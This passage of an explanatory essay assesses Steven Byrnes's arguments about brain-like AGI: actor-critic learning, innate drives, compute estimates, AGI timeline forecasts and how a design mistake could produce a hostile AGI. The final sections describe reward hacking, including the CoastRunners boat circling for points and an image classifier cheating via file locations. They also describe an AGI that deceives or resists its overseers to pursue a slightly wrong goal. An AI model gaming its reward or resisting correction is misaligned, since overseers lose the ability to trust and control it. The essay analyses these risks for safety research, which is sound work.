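A "value" is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

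Suppose a rat stands at a lever, and its critic gives this situation a value of 0.4. The rat presses the lever and gets a food pellet, a reward of 1. No more reward follows, so the next value is 0. With γ at 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is positive because the pellet was better than the critic predicted. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new value is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

If the same thing happens again, the error shrinks to 0.3 and the value rises to 0.85. If the lever then gives nothing, the error is −0.85 and the value falls to 0.425.

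The "next value" term is there because most useful actions aren't rewarded immediately. Suppose the rat has to go through a doorway to reach the lever, and the critic gives the doorway a value of 0.2. There is no food in the doorway, so the reward there is 0. But the first pellet raised the lever's value to 0.7, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.43, and the doorway's value rises to 0.415. With enough practice, things that lead to the doorway become attractive too. Byrnes thinks something like this turns innate drives into ordinary desires, so that a hungry person ends up wanting to go to a particular restaurant.

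This method is called temporal-difference learning, and there is good evidence that brains do something similar. Marblestone notes that the activity of some dopamine neurons closely follows this kind of prediction error. Byrnes thinks the brain's version is stranger than the textbook one, in which the reward depends on the situation and the action. He says the brain's reward also depends on what the animal is thinking.

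According to Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), Amitai Shenhav, whose lab models how people make choices, said that reinforcement learning models of motivation work well for simple laboratory tasks but run into fundamental obstacles with ordinary behaviour, such as driving while adjusting the radio and talking to a child in the back seat. He suggested that the brain may not represent goals explicitly, and that "RL is probably over." This is a real challenge to the example of the woman and her noodles, in which definite plans receive definite scores, but less of a challenge to the example of the child and the stove. Byrnes's loose use of the terms makes his claim about the brain easier to defend, but it also means that a design can pass his test and still work very differently from a brain.

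### The reward function slot

The update rule uses a reward but doesn't specify what the reward is for. In an animal, genes determine that. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third post of his series, Byrnes asks why squirrels and people learn to do different things if their cortexes run roughly similar algorithms. His main answer is that they get different rewards. For instance, a squirrel's brainstem might reward it for burying nuts, while a human's rewards high social status.

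Byrnes calls the equivalent place in a brain-like AGI's code a slot, which programmers could fill with anything. They already do this with game-playing systems, where one learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

The arithmetic above shows why Byrnes thinks MuZero would never acquire a goal if every reward were zero. If the critic's values start at zero, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 at every step, so they stay there. If they start at random numbers, the updates shrink them towards zero because there are no rewards to keep them up.

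This shows convincingly that a system's goals must come from somewhere, but it can't show that human goals all come from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many people would say that a hunger striker's desire to eat comes from instinct and her desire for freedom comes from reason. Byrnes thinks both ultimately come from innate drives, because any chain of reasons has to end in something that just feels good or bad. He supports this with Hume's law, the principle that facts about how things are can't establish how they ought to be, though he acknowledges that some philosophers reject it.

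The comparison with MuZero is also inexact. MuZero's world-model learns only what helps it predict rewards, values and good moves. Byrnes thinks the cortex also learns by predicting the next sensory input, regardless of reward. A brain-like system without rewards might therefore learn a fair amount about how the world works and still not want anything.

### Human-like thinking with nonhuman motives

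Byrnes argues that a machine could think like a person without caring about the things people care about. He thinks only a few human drives are necessary for intelligence. Curiosity is probably one of them, at least early in training. Without it, a system that knew nothing would have little reason to explore. Later on, it might seek out information because it had learned that information is useful. An AGI might also need a drive to pay attention to people and speech, as human babies seem to have. Otherwise it might keep finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds forever.

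Byrnes argues that a mind could be highly intelligent without other human drives, such as compassion, guilt, loyalty, the sense of fairness, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he says he has known well. They understood science and language and could carry out elaborate plans. They could also answer questions about ethics correctly, but the answers didn't motivate them. He adds that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who is missing her amygdala, all have general intelligence and very different social drives.

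These examples show that general intelligence is compatible with a wide range of social drives, but not that it is compatible with having none. Byrnes thinks sociopaths keep some social instincts, since they find manipulating people more interesting than manipulating toys, and that interest may have helped them learn about people. But his argument only requires a mind whose drives don't make it care about people, even if some of those drives are social.

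An AGI could also have drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. Byrnes is sure that a machine-learning researcher asked to build an AI that does this by reinforcement learning would include the balance in the reward function, because that is the obvious approach. He thinks programmers will choose an AGI's drives this way unless somebody gives them a better option. A bank balance is easy to measure, but nobody knows how the brain produces compassion, and programmers can build a powerful system without finding out.

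Byrnes says that some of the best drives for safety may be ones that no human has. For example, a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants would be unlike anything in the human brain. Many people would welcome such a drive, but nobody knows how to code it.

Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Numenta, sees the brain much as Byrnes does but draws a more comforting conclusion. He points out that a cortex has no goals of its own, so a machine that copied only the cortex would be as harmless as a map. Greed and the will to survive come from older parts of the brain, which he doesn't plan to copy. Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would be harmless, but he objects that people want AGI to do things, so they will attach some steering system to the artificial cortex, and the danger depends on what they attach. A commenter on *Two subsystems* suggests attaching something unlike an animal's drives, such as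 written instructions. That might be safer, but it would be a different design from the one Byrnes describes, and somebody would have to show that it could still figure things out for itself.

### Is the brain really divided this way?

A machine could pass the actor-critic test even if Byrnes were wrong about the anatomy. But if the brain does keep most of its learning in one place and its drives in another, it is much easier to see how engineers could copy one without the other.

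Byrnes makes several arguments about the parts of the brain that learn, starting with their size. The cortex and striatum take up about 80% of the human brain and the cerebellum about 10%. He also compares species by the share of the brain that belongs to the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum. That share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees and 77% in certain parrots, but 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. Animals that behave more flexibly tend to have a larger share. This suggests that the telencephalon is important for intelligence, but we would expect the same pattern if it were full of inherited knowledge.

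Newborn babies are a better test. If the cortex has to learn everything, whatever they can do at birth should come from somewhere else. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, but takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. They think researchers have often credited the cortex with things the brainstem does.

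But the experiments are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may just be excited. Learning can start in the womb, and a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds of experience. Byrnes admits he doesn't know which of these experiments to trust.

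Byrnes also argues from the brain's wiring. The adult cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in a huge number of combinations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so he doubts that it could specify each connection and thinks the fine details are random. In fruit flies, the equivalent cells do have different connections in genetically identical animals. If the details are random, the next cells along can't use the mixtures until they learn what the mixtures mean. The argument is strong for circuits that have such cells, which include many areas of the cortex but not all.

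Evidence about the Steering Subsystem comes from an atlas of the mouse brain that Fei Chen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They sorted cells into types according to which genes were active in them. Marblestone reports that a disproportionate number of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He says this is what people would expect if Byrnes's theory were right. A learning system can reuse the same few components, while a collection of separate instincts needs many specialised parts. This evidence is suggestive, but a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do. It would also miss any knowledge that evolution could have stored in how similar cells connect to each other.

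Studies of particular circuits give more direct evidence. Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help to make isolation unpleasant, so that a lonely mouse looks for company and socialises more when it finds some. David Anderson's lab at Caltech found a different hypothalamic circuit that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control whether it mates. Byrnes adds that researchers have been as successful at finding cell groups for parenting in the rodent hypothalamus as they have for aggression, and he expects the same to hold for people. These findings make it much more plausible that social drives evolved in the hypothalamus. They don't rule out that some evolved in the cortex as well, and findings about loneliness in mice may not extend to the human sense of justice.

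Marblestone also discusses animals whose rewards depend on more than food and pain. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate instead of practising, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to its own part of the fly's learning centre. Both cases fit Byrnes's idea that brains use many teaching signals, and that some of them depend on what the animal has already learned. Marblestone finds the theory persuasive but says its details are far from confirmed. He thinks a proper test would take very large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

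### The case for a cortex with built-in knowledge

The main opponents of this picture think evolution built a good deal of knowledge into the cortex. Pinker, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and many other evolutionary psychologists see the mind as a collection of specialised modules that natural selection shaped for jobs such as learning language or detecting cheats. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum also thinks people start life with a rich set of concepts. Other researchers compare evolution to a neural network's first round of training. On this view, a baby's cortex is already partly trained at birth.

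This is partly right. A foal can stand within hours of birth, before it has had time to learn how by trial and error. Tony Zador argued in a 2019 paper that animals in general depend much more on innate wiring than on clever learning. But the foal's ability might be in its brainstem, which would be consistent with Byrnes's view. Byrnes fairly complains that Zador's paper never considers whether the cortex might rely less on innate wiring than the brainstem does. To refute Byrnes, researchers would need to find a useful skill that the cortex itself performs before it has had a chance to learn.

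Byrnes's hypothesis also allows more than its name suggests. Under "learning from scratch", the genes can supply the learning algorithm, a plan of the large-scale wiring, and a tendency to notice some patterns more easily than others. He says he would still call it learning from scratch if 50,000 parts of the cortex ran 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms. An evolutionary psychologist could fit a lot of specialised preparation into that description, so part of the disagreement may be about words.

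Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of trying to explain facts about the brain under this assumption and finding that the explanations work well. That is a reasonable way to arrive at a theory, but other people can't easily check it, and someone with a different theory might report the same experience.

The safety argument may not depend much on who is right. When a reader suggested that a mostly blank circuit might contain a few ready-made predictors, Byrnes replied that this would make his hypothesis false but would not change its main lessons, because the brain would still need a learning algorithm and signals to train it. If evolution put a great deal of knowledge in the cortex, engineers would have more to copy and brain-like AGI would be harder to build than he thinks, but they would still have to decide what to reward.

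### Five examples

A chatbot isn't brain-like in Byrnes's sense, though this is the hardest of the five cases. It gets most of its abilities by learning to predict human-written text, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Marblestone adds that no current AI learns continuously in the full sense, as a brain does. But some methods for fine-tuning chatbots use an actor and a critic, and a chatbot that writes out several plans before choosing one is doing something like search. Byrnes once listed features of human thought that he believed popular AI systems lacked, including the ability to combine immediate actions with flexible long-term plans. When a reader asked whether language models that reason step by step could already do this, Byrnes deleted the passage, saying that something like it was true but would take work to state precisely. His classification therefore depends mainly on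 where a chatbot's abilities come from, and it would become doubtful if developers got most of them from reinforcement learning.

MuZero is nowhere near AGI, but it has all the parts a design needs to count as brain-like. Before each move, it uses its world-model to simulate a branching tree of possible futures, with one part of its network suggesting promising moves and another estimating their value. Julian Schrittwieser, Ioannis Antonoglou and Thomas Hubert at DeepMind developed it from an earlier Go program, and according to *Two-Way Winner* it was the first system of its kind to achieve the best results on both board games and Atari video games. It also differs greatly from a brain. Its experience comes in separate games, and one game affects the next only through what the program learns. A person's life is continuous, so breaking a promise on Monday can still cause trouble on Friday.

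Yann LeCun's proposed route to AGI is probably brain-like as well. His architecture has a world-model, an actor that looks for good sequences of actions, built-in costs that the system tries to keep low, and a critic that learns to predict those costs. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. LeCun wants planning to replace trial and error as far as possible, so a strict definition of "reinforcement learning" might exclude his design, but Byrnes's loose definition includes it. Marblestone also sees substantial overlap between LeCun's views and Byrnes's. In a 2023 post, Byrnes argued that LeCun's plan "has an unsolved technical alignment problem," a criticism he would make of anyone who hasn't worked out how to specify a safe reward.

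Using a chip with artificial spiking neurons doesn't make a system brain-like in this sense, since the chip could be running a spam filter. A brain-like AGI doesn't need such a chip either, and could run in an ordinary data centre. Engineers often call these chips "brain-like" and hope they will use less power than ordinary ones. Other researchers use the word for software whose artificial neurons behave more like real ones. Both uses are legitimate, but they refer to a different kind of resemblance to the brain.

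If Byrnes is right about the brain, a whole brain emulation would pass the actor-critic test, since it would do whatever the original brain did. But he doesn't use "brain-like AGI" to refer to emulations. An emulation copies one person's trained model, including her memories and personality, while a brain-like AGI would share only the brain's learning principles and develop its own knowledge. A faithful emulation would also copy the hypothalamus and brainstem, so it would inherit that person's compassion and her fear of spiders. The builders of a brain-like AGI would have to work out how such drives operate and program them in. Byrnes is pessimistic about uploading a brain without reverse-engineering it first. If he is right, people will probably understand the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI before they can emulate anyone.

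## How to estimate whether and when brain-like AGI will be built

Every human brain is a working example of general intelligence, and as far as anyone knows it runs on ordinary physics, so it would be strange if no machine could ever do the same. Most people who doubt that brain-like AGI will arrive think that the brain is too complicated to copy, that intelligence needs something a computer lacks, or that nobody is really trying. Others accept that it is possible but expect LLMs to become AGI long before anyone works out how the brain does it, a view that has become much harder to dismiss since 2025.

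### Is the brain too complicated?

Byrnes thinks engineers need only the brain's learning algorithm to build brain-like AGI, not what the algorithm has learned. Similarly, a few hundred lines of code are enough to train a small language model with millions of learned numbers. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and Byrnes agrees that nobody could ever write out what they all do, but he thinks engineers can ignore nearly all of that detail.

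The brain's learning algorithm is also limited in complexity, because it has to fit in a genome of less than a gigabyte, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. That still allows a lot of complexity, since a gigabyte has room for about 25 million lines of code. Even a short algorithm can be hard to find. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century and still can't say how it learns.

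Engineers could probably save more work by skipping most of the Steering Subsystem, if Byrnes is right that intelligence requires only a few innate drives.

The brain's complexity is a good reason to expect that building brain-like AGI will take a long time, but it doesn't show that people will never succeed.

### Does intelligence need a body or a society?

If intelligence needs a body, engineers can supply a virtual or robotic one. It is harder to answer the objection that intelligence depends on society, and that a single brain may not contain what engineers want to copy. People achieve very little alone. They learn language from their parents and science from their teachers, and most of their progress comes from trial and error by large numbers of people.

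Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that human brains enabled billions of people, over thousands of years, to create language, science and a $100 trillion economy from scratch. Brain-like AGIs could therefore also cooperate to build a civilisation, and he regards a billion AGIs that exchange ideas as a single, more expensive AGI. He also thinks people confuse intelligence with "book smarts". Charm comes from the brain too, he says, so a machine with the brain's abilities could learn to work with others and win them over.

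The comparison with rocks shows that a civilisation needs brains, which is not in dispute. Someone who makes the objection could answer that the brains also needed thousands of years. A new AGI would have a head start because it could read what people have already written, but it would still have to wait for experiments to finish and customers to decide. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that one machine would match a whole society on its first day, but not a reason to doubt that people can build brain-like AGI.

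### Is silicon unsuitable?

A pocket calculator and a person with a pencil can both do long division, although they have almost no parts in common. If intelligence comes from an algorithm, the choice of material should affect how fast it runs and how much it costs to run, but shouldn't make it impossible. Running costs could still matter, because the brain uses about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb, and computers are much less efficient at many of the things it does.

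Byrnes's answer is that a machine could waste an enormous amount of electricity and still be worth running. Suppose it used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, and electricity cost $0.10 per kilowatt-hour:

20 watts × 1,000 = 20 kilowatts

20 kilowatts × $0.10 = $2 an hour

When he made this argument, the minimum wage in Massachusetts, where he lives, was $14.25 an hour.

Byrnes originally claimed that a machine could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. He remembered the brain's power use as 12 watts, which gives $12 an hour. A reader pointed out that the usual figure is 20 watts. That gives $18 an hour even at $0.09 per kilowatt-hour, among the lowest prices in the United States, and $80 at a recent data-centre quote of about $0.40. Byrnes traced the estimates back to a 1957 source, admitted that he should have checked, and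 lowered the factor to 1,000. At the data-centre price, the corrected machine would cost $8 an hour, so his argument still holds with some margin.

The same reader thought that people would build a demonstration even if it were a million times less energy-efficient than a brain. The electricity would cost $2,000 an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, which is far too much for most jobs, but a company testing its design could easily afford it.

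### How much computing does a brain do?

The electricity bill leaves out the price of the chips, and the number of chips depends on how much computing the brain does. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this in a 2020 report. One of his methods counts the signals that cross synapses and multiplies them by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reproduce the effect of each. With plausible round numbers, the sum looks like this:

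10^14 synapses × 1 signal per second × 10 operations per signal = 10^15 operations per second

None of these inputs is known precisely, and Carlsmith's estimate using this method ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. After comparing it with other methods, he concluded that 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. Byrnes's own guess is lower, at about 10^14.

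Nvidia's B200, a data-centre AI chip, can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI training, which is more than either Carlsmith's central figure or Byrnes's. It draws about 1,000 watts, 50 times as much as a brain, and that electricity costs 10 cents an hour at Byrnes's price. If the chip cost $40,000 and lasted five years, the hardware would add about 91 cents an hour. But if brain-like AGI needed 10^21 operations per second, it would take 500,000 of these chips, five times as many as OpenAI used to train Astra.

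These figures cover only running a mind, which would also have to learn. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so a brain doing 10^15 operations per second does about 6 × 10^23 operations by age 20. A thousand B200s could do that many in less than four days at full speed. In practice, chips are idle much of the time while data is moved to them, and researchers would go through many failed attempts before finding an algorithm that worked.

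Even with these allowances, today's hardware is probably sufficient for brain-like AGI. The difficult part is creating "the right software," which Carlsmith's estimate assumes.

### Is anybody trying?

Some neuroscientists object that neither they nor their colleagues are trying to build AGI. This is true of most of them, but engineers can still use their findings to build it. For example, a neuroscientist who wants to understand epilepsy may discover and publish something about how the cortex learns. Byrnes goes further and says that practically everyone in computational neuroscience and machine learning is trying to work out the details of the brain's learning algorithm. These details are the last thing he hopes people learn about the brain, because he thinks they would help a great deal with building AGI and only slightly with making it safe.

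"Practically everyone" is an exaggeration. But his definition also covers people who reinvent the brain's methods without opening a neuroscience textbook, and some of them have plenty of money:

- Keen Technologies, which the game programmer John Carmack founded, raised $20 million in August 2022. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later joined its work on agents that learn from experience.
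- Flapping Airplanes, which takes some inspiration from the brain and wants AI to learn from far less data, announced $180 million in January 2026.
- AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, announced $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop AI with world-models.
- Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, announced $1.1 billion in April 2026. It wants to build systems that learn by reinforcement learning instead of from human writing.

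None of these companies plans to copy the brain in detail, but their designs are much closer to what Byrnes describes than an LLM is. In early 2026, in the interview *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Byrnes told Shapira that reinforcement learning was "kind of a forgotten backwater" and that he both expected and feared its growth. The two billion-dollar investments followed within a few months, which supports his expectation. Money alone won't produce the missing algorithm, but people are now clearly looking for it.

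### Could LLMs get there first?

Byrnes doubts, for several reasons, that LLMs will become AGI without any help from neuroscience. Many people expect that they will, and most AI investment still goes to LLMs.

His main reason is that LLMs get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation. During training, a model sees what people wrote and directly adopts the habit of writing it. People can't do this. A child who has watched her father ride a bicycle for years will still fall off the first time she tries. Byrnes thinks this kind of learning makes LLMs easier to manage, because they pick up human ways of responding to instructions. But he argues that it also prevents them from going far beyond what people already know, as human societies have done many times.

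Byrnes also points out that people invented language, and that deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language as recently as the 1970s and 1980s. He says that even billions of LLMs with thousands of years couldn't invent language unless their training data already contained it. That is plausible but untested. It also matters less than it seems to, because real LLMs do have that data, and a machine that can't invent language could still invent a better AI.

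His other reason, which also underlies his company example, is that LLMs need people to assign them tasks and keep long projects on course. This claim was easy to defend in 2024, but by the end of 2026 the evidence against it had become much stronger, especially in programming, mathematics and AI research.

Liron Shapira, the interviewer and a career software engineer, said that by early 2026 he hardly looked at his code. He told an AI agent what he wanted, and it did in half an hour what would have taken him a weekend. Byrnes answered that he believed such reports and that the agents seemed to be an important development. He added that he hadn't installed one himself and probably knew less than Shapira about recent progress in AI capabilities. His candid answer makes his confidence about the limits of LLMs less persuasive.

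The results in mathematics are a more direct challenge, because solving an open problem means finding something that nobody had written down. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems and to many others. In *AI #189*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it the biggest day so far in the history of mathematics. Each problem took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's "Pro" service. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Some of the solutions may be wrong, but the result would still be impressive unless most of them were.

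OpenAI's earlier proof about fluid flow shows how hard it can be to tell what a model discovered for itself. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, helped by AI systems that included OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. When OpenAI researchers told Buckmaster about their proof, he asked whether their model had trained on his Codex sessions, which contained all the drafts. If it had, the model might have been finishing somebody else's argument. This account is second-hand, from *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024 on the forum LessWrong. It would be surprising if the same explanation covered 90 different problems.

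Byrnes can still reply that mathematics suits LLMs unusually well. A computer can often check a proof in seconds, so a developer can let a model try thousands of times and reward the attempts that succeed, whereas someone who founds a company may wait years to find out whether the plan was any good. This reply is reasonable, but it makes a narrower claim than his original one, that LLMs can't figure out things beyond what people know.

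### AI that speeds up AI research

Research requires somebody to decide which questions are worth asking. In November 2026, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) covered a redacted report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

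METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the remaining work on AGI would have taken six years at the old pace, it would take about four years and seven months at 1.3 times that pace, three years at twice the pace, and two years at three times the pace. These estimates are too long if each new model also helps to build the next one faster. But nobody knows whether the remaining work would take six years or sixty at the old pace.

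The people who reacted most strongly to the report were already worried about fast progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, who moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier put the chance of acceleration on this scale at only about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had been describing the same thing.

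Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, is also convinced. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it starts to automate AI research, the way he says it already has with mathematics.

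But in the discussion that followed METR's report, many people identified "research taste" as the main thing holding AI back, because human researchers still have better ideas about what to try. The forecast depends on whether LLMs can acquire this ability. Mowshowitz notes elsewhere that AIs are good at the kind of research taste people can measure, and Byrnes would expect them to have more trouble with the rest.

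### What Byrnes says now

Byrnes's latest review of his work, the December 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*, begins with the same account of the danger as the 2025 edition, with minor updates. He still says the brain's learning algorithm is different from LLMs and more powerful. For the full argument, he refers readers to an essay he published in 2025, before the results in mathematics and METR's report. He could be right, but his 2025 argument can't explain why LLMs did so well in 2026.

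He has never been certain that brain-like AGI would come first. He thinks brain-like AGI, AGI from something like today's methods, and AGI from some third approach are all likely enough to plan for. He compares the situation to someone in 1870 guessing how people would eventually fly. One person might have expected a machine like a bird, and another something like an airship. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but left out the flapping, used propellers like those on airships, and added many ideas of their own.

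AGI could be a similar mixture. Some alignment researchers expect developers to enable LLMs to keep learning and to manage their own long projects. If developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to do this, the result might have many of the features Byrnes worries about, even though it began as an LLM.

LLMs could also invent brain-like AGI. If they become good enough to take over AI research, they will presumably look for better learning algorithms, and the one in the human brain is an obvious place to start. In that case Byrnes would be right that the brain's algorithm is more powerful, but brain-like AGI would arrive much sooner than he expects.

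It now looks at least plausible that LLMs will automate most AI research before anyone builds brain-like AGI, and there is a great deal of evidence against giving this only a small chance. But it isn't certain, because nobody has shown that an LLM can choose its own goals and pursue them for years. If LLMs stall at that point, Byrnes's alternative becomes more important.

### The forecasts

In January 2026, Byrnes wrote that he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, which means between 2031 and 2051. He is not confident in this range and says it might take less than 5 years or more than 25.

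Other forecasters often give much earlier dates, but few of them are forecasting the same thing. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" could take over AI research, even if it were useless at other jobs. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" could automate all white-collar work. The group's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might think that 2027 is more likely than any other single year and still think that AGI will probably arrive after 2030.

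The table also includes a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the source of the 69-year gap between two ways of asking about automation. The survey is old for this subject, but it covers thousands of researchers rather than a few people who think about AGI full-time.

| Who made the forecast | What they were forecasting | When they expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, January 2026 | Superintelligent brain-like AGI | 2031 to 2051, perhaps earlier or later |
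| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that could take over every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by April 2025 | AGI, with no shared definition | Within five years |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | AGI | 2027 as the most likely year, with later medians |
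| Legg, September 2026 | "Minimal" AGI, which can do the kinds of mental things people typically can | Even odds by 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under even odds for 2027 |

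Legg's forecast is the steadiest. According to CNA, he said in September 2026 that he was still comfortable with it, while other people were moving their dates by years. Like the three executives, he works for a company that benefits when investors think AGI is close. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project don't have that motive, but they relied on METR's report more than on any other piece of evidence. If METR's estimate turned out to be closer to 1.3 than 2, they would have to move their dates back.

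The dates also depend on what people decide to do. The AI Futures Project assumed in its forecast that nobody would deliberately slow AI development by much, and then called for the whole industry to pause. If governments or companies took that advice, the forecast dates would be too early.

Byrnes's range and the AI Futures Project's dates can both be right. LLMs might take over AI research in 2027 but not find an algorithm as good as the brain's until 2031 or later, especially if the search requires slow experiments on real brains. But if they found it within a year, brain-like AGI would arrive before the start of his range. Someone who thinks LLMs will stall should give more weight to the later part of his range, and anyone who is unsure needs a wider range than either main estimate.

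## Whether a design mistake could produce a hostile AGI

When ordinary software has a serious fault, it usually crashes, freezes or prints nonsense. So people often object that a badly designed AGI would fail to work, and that an AI would harm people only if someone had built it to.

Some faults damage a system's competence. If the route-finding code in a satnav breaks, the driver gets useless directions or none at all. But a fault can also leave the competence intact and misdirect it. If the driver picks the wrong Newport from the list, the satnav takes her efficiently to a town 150 miles from her hotel, and better route-finding would only get her there sooner.

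Developers are also more likely to catch faults that damage a system's competence than faults in its goals, because products that don't work are hard to sell. A system that is very good at pursuing a slightly wrong goal can look successful for a long time.

A hostile AGI here means one that would deceive or harm people if they got in the way of something it wanted. Nobody in this debate needs to assume that a bug would make it hate people, because it could harm them without hating them, just as builders can drain a pond without disliking the frogs in it.

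Byrnes thinks a design mistake could produce a hostile AGI for three reasons. An intelligent machine doesn't necessarily have good goals, a goal that is slightly wrong can have terrible results, and almost any goal gives a machine some reason to resist the people in charge of it.

### Would a smarter machine have better goals?

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with nearly any level of intelligence can have nearly any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Byrnes's arguments from Hume's law and from sociopaths support this thesis.

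*The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), the tenth post in Byrnes's series, argues that a design mistake could make a brain-like AGI hostile even though it would know what its designers meant. Many people find this hard to believe, but Byrnes points out that understanding a goal is different from adopting it. He borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell people that they created humanity and made a mistake, because people were supposed to eat their children. Even if the aliens could prove it, nobody would want the corrected gene.

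The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, though. Ben Goertzel, who helped choose the name AGI, made this objection in 2010. He agreed that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably be bad for people, but pointed out that nobody is going to build a random mind, because engineers will choose the design and then teach the system.

Byrnes doesn't dispute this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he says that minds don't appear out of nowhere, so people have to look at the particular algorithm and ask what goals it would tend to have. The orthogonality thesis therefore removes one reason to expect AGI to be safe, but it can't show that any actual AGI would be dangerous.

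Goertzel also doubts that a mind able to rethink everything it knew would keep pursuing a stupid goal. Goals can change as understanding improves, as when a religious person who wants to get into heaven decides that there is no heaven. But Byrnes sees this as another danger, because the new goal won't necessarily be better. He imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, decides that everything is conscious, and stops valuing people's lives above the existence of rocks. An AGI might lack the human instincts that usually still guide people when they revise their values.

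### When the measure is slightly wrong

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in the 1970s that statistics stopped being reliable once governments used them as targets. Byrnes explains it as the difference between pursuing exactly what people want and pursuing a reasonable-sounding measure of it. In a well-known story, a Soviet factory with a limited supply of leather got a bonus based on the number of shoes it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny ones.

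OpenAI reported a real case in 2016. Its researchers had used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a program trying to get a high score would also try to finish the race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. Even though the boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average about 20% more than human players.

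Steering a burning boat in a tight circle at the right moments takes skill, so the system was misdirected rather than broken. Byrnes argues that developers can't easily preserve an AI's cleverness while preventing it from exploiting loopholes. People use AI because it finds solutions they wouldn't have thought of, but a search for unexpected ways to meet a target will also find ones its designers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. For example, one evolutionary search for image-recognition programs produced a program that guessed what was in each picture from the file's location on the hard drive.

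A better search makes the problem worse. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 possible plans exploits a loophole, and that those plans always score highest. If a system tries n plans at random and picks the best, then

chance of choosing a loophole = 1 − 0.999^n

The chance is about 1% with 10 plans, 63% with 1,000, and over 99.99% with 10,000. The flaw in the measure is the same each time, so a weak system could behave well for years under a reward function that would be disastrous in a stronger one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly argues that developers of general-purpose AI inevitably specify their aims imperfectly and train on limited data, and that this does little damage as long as something limits how hard the system optimises.

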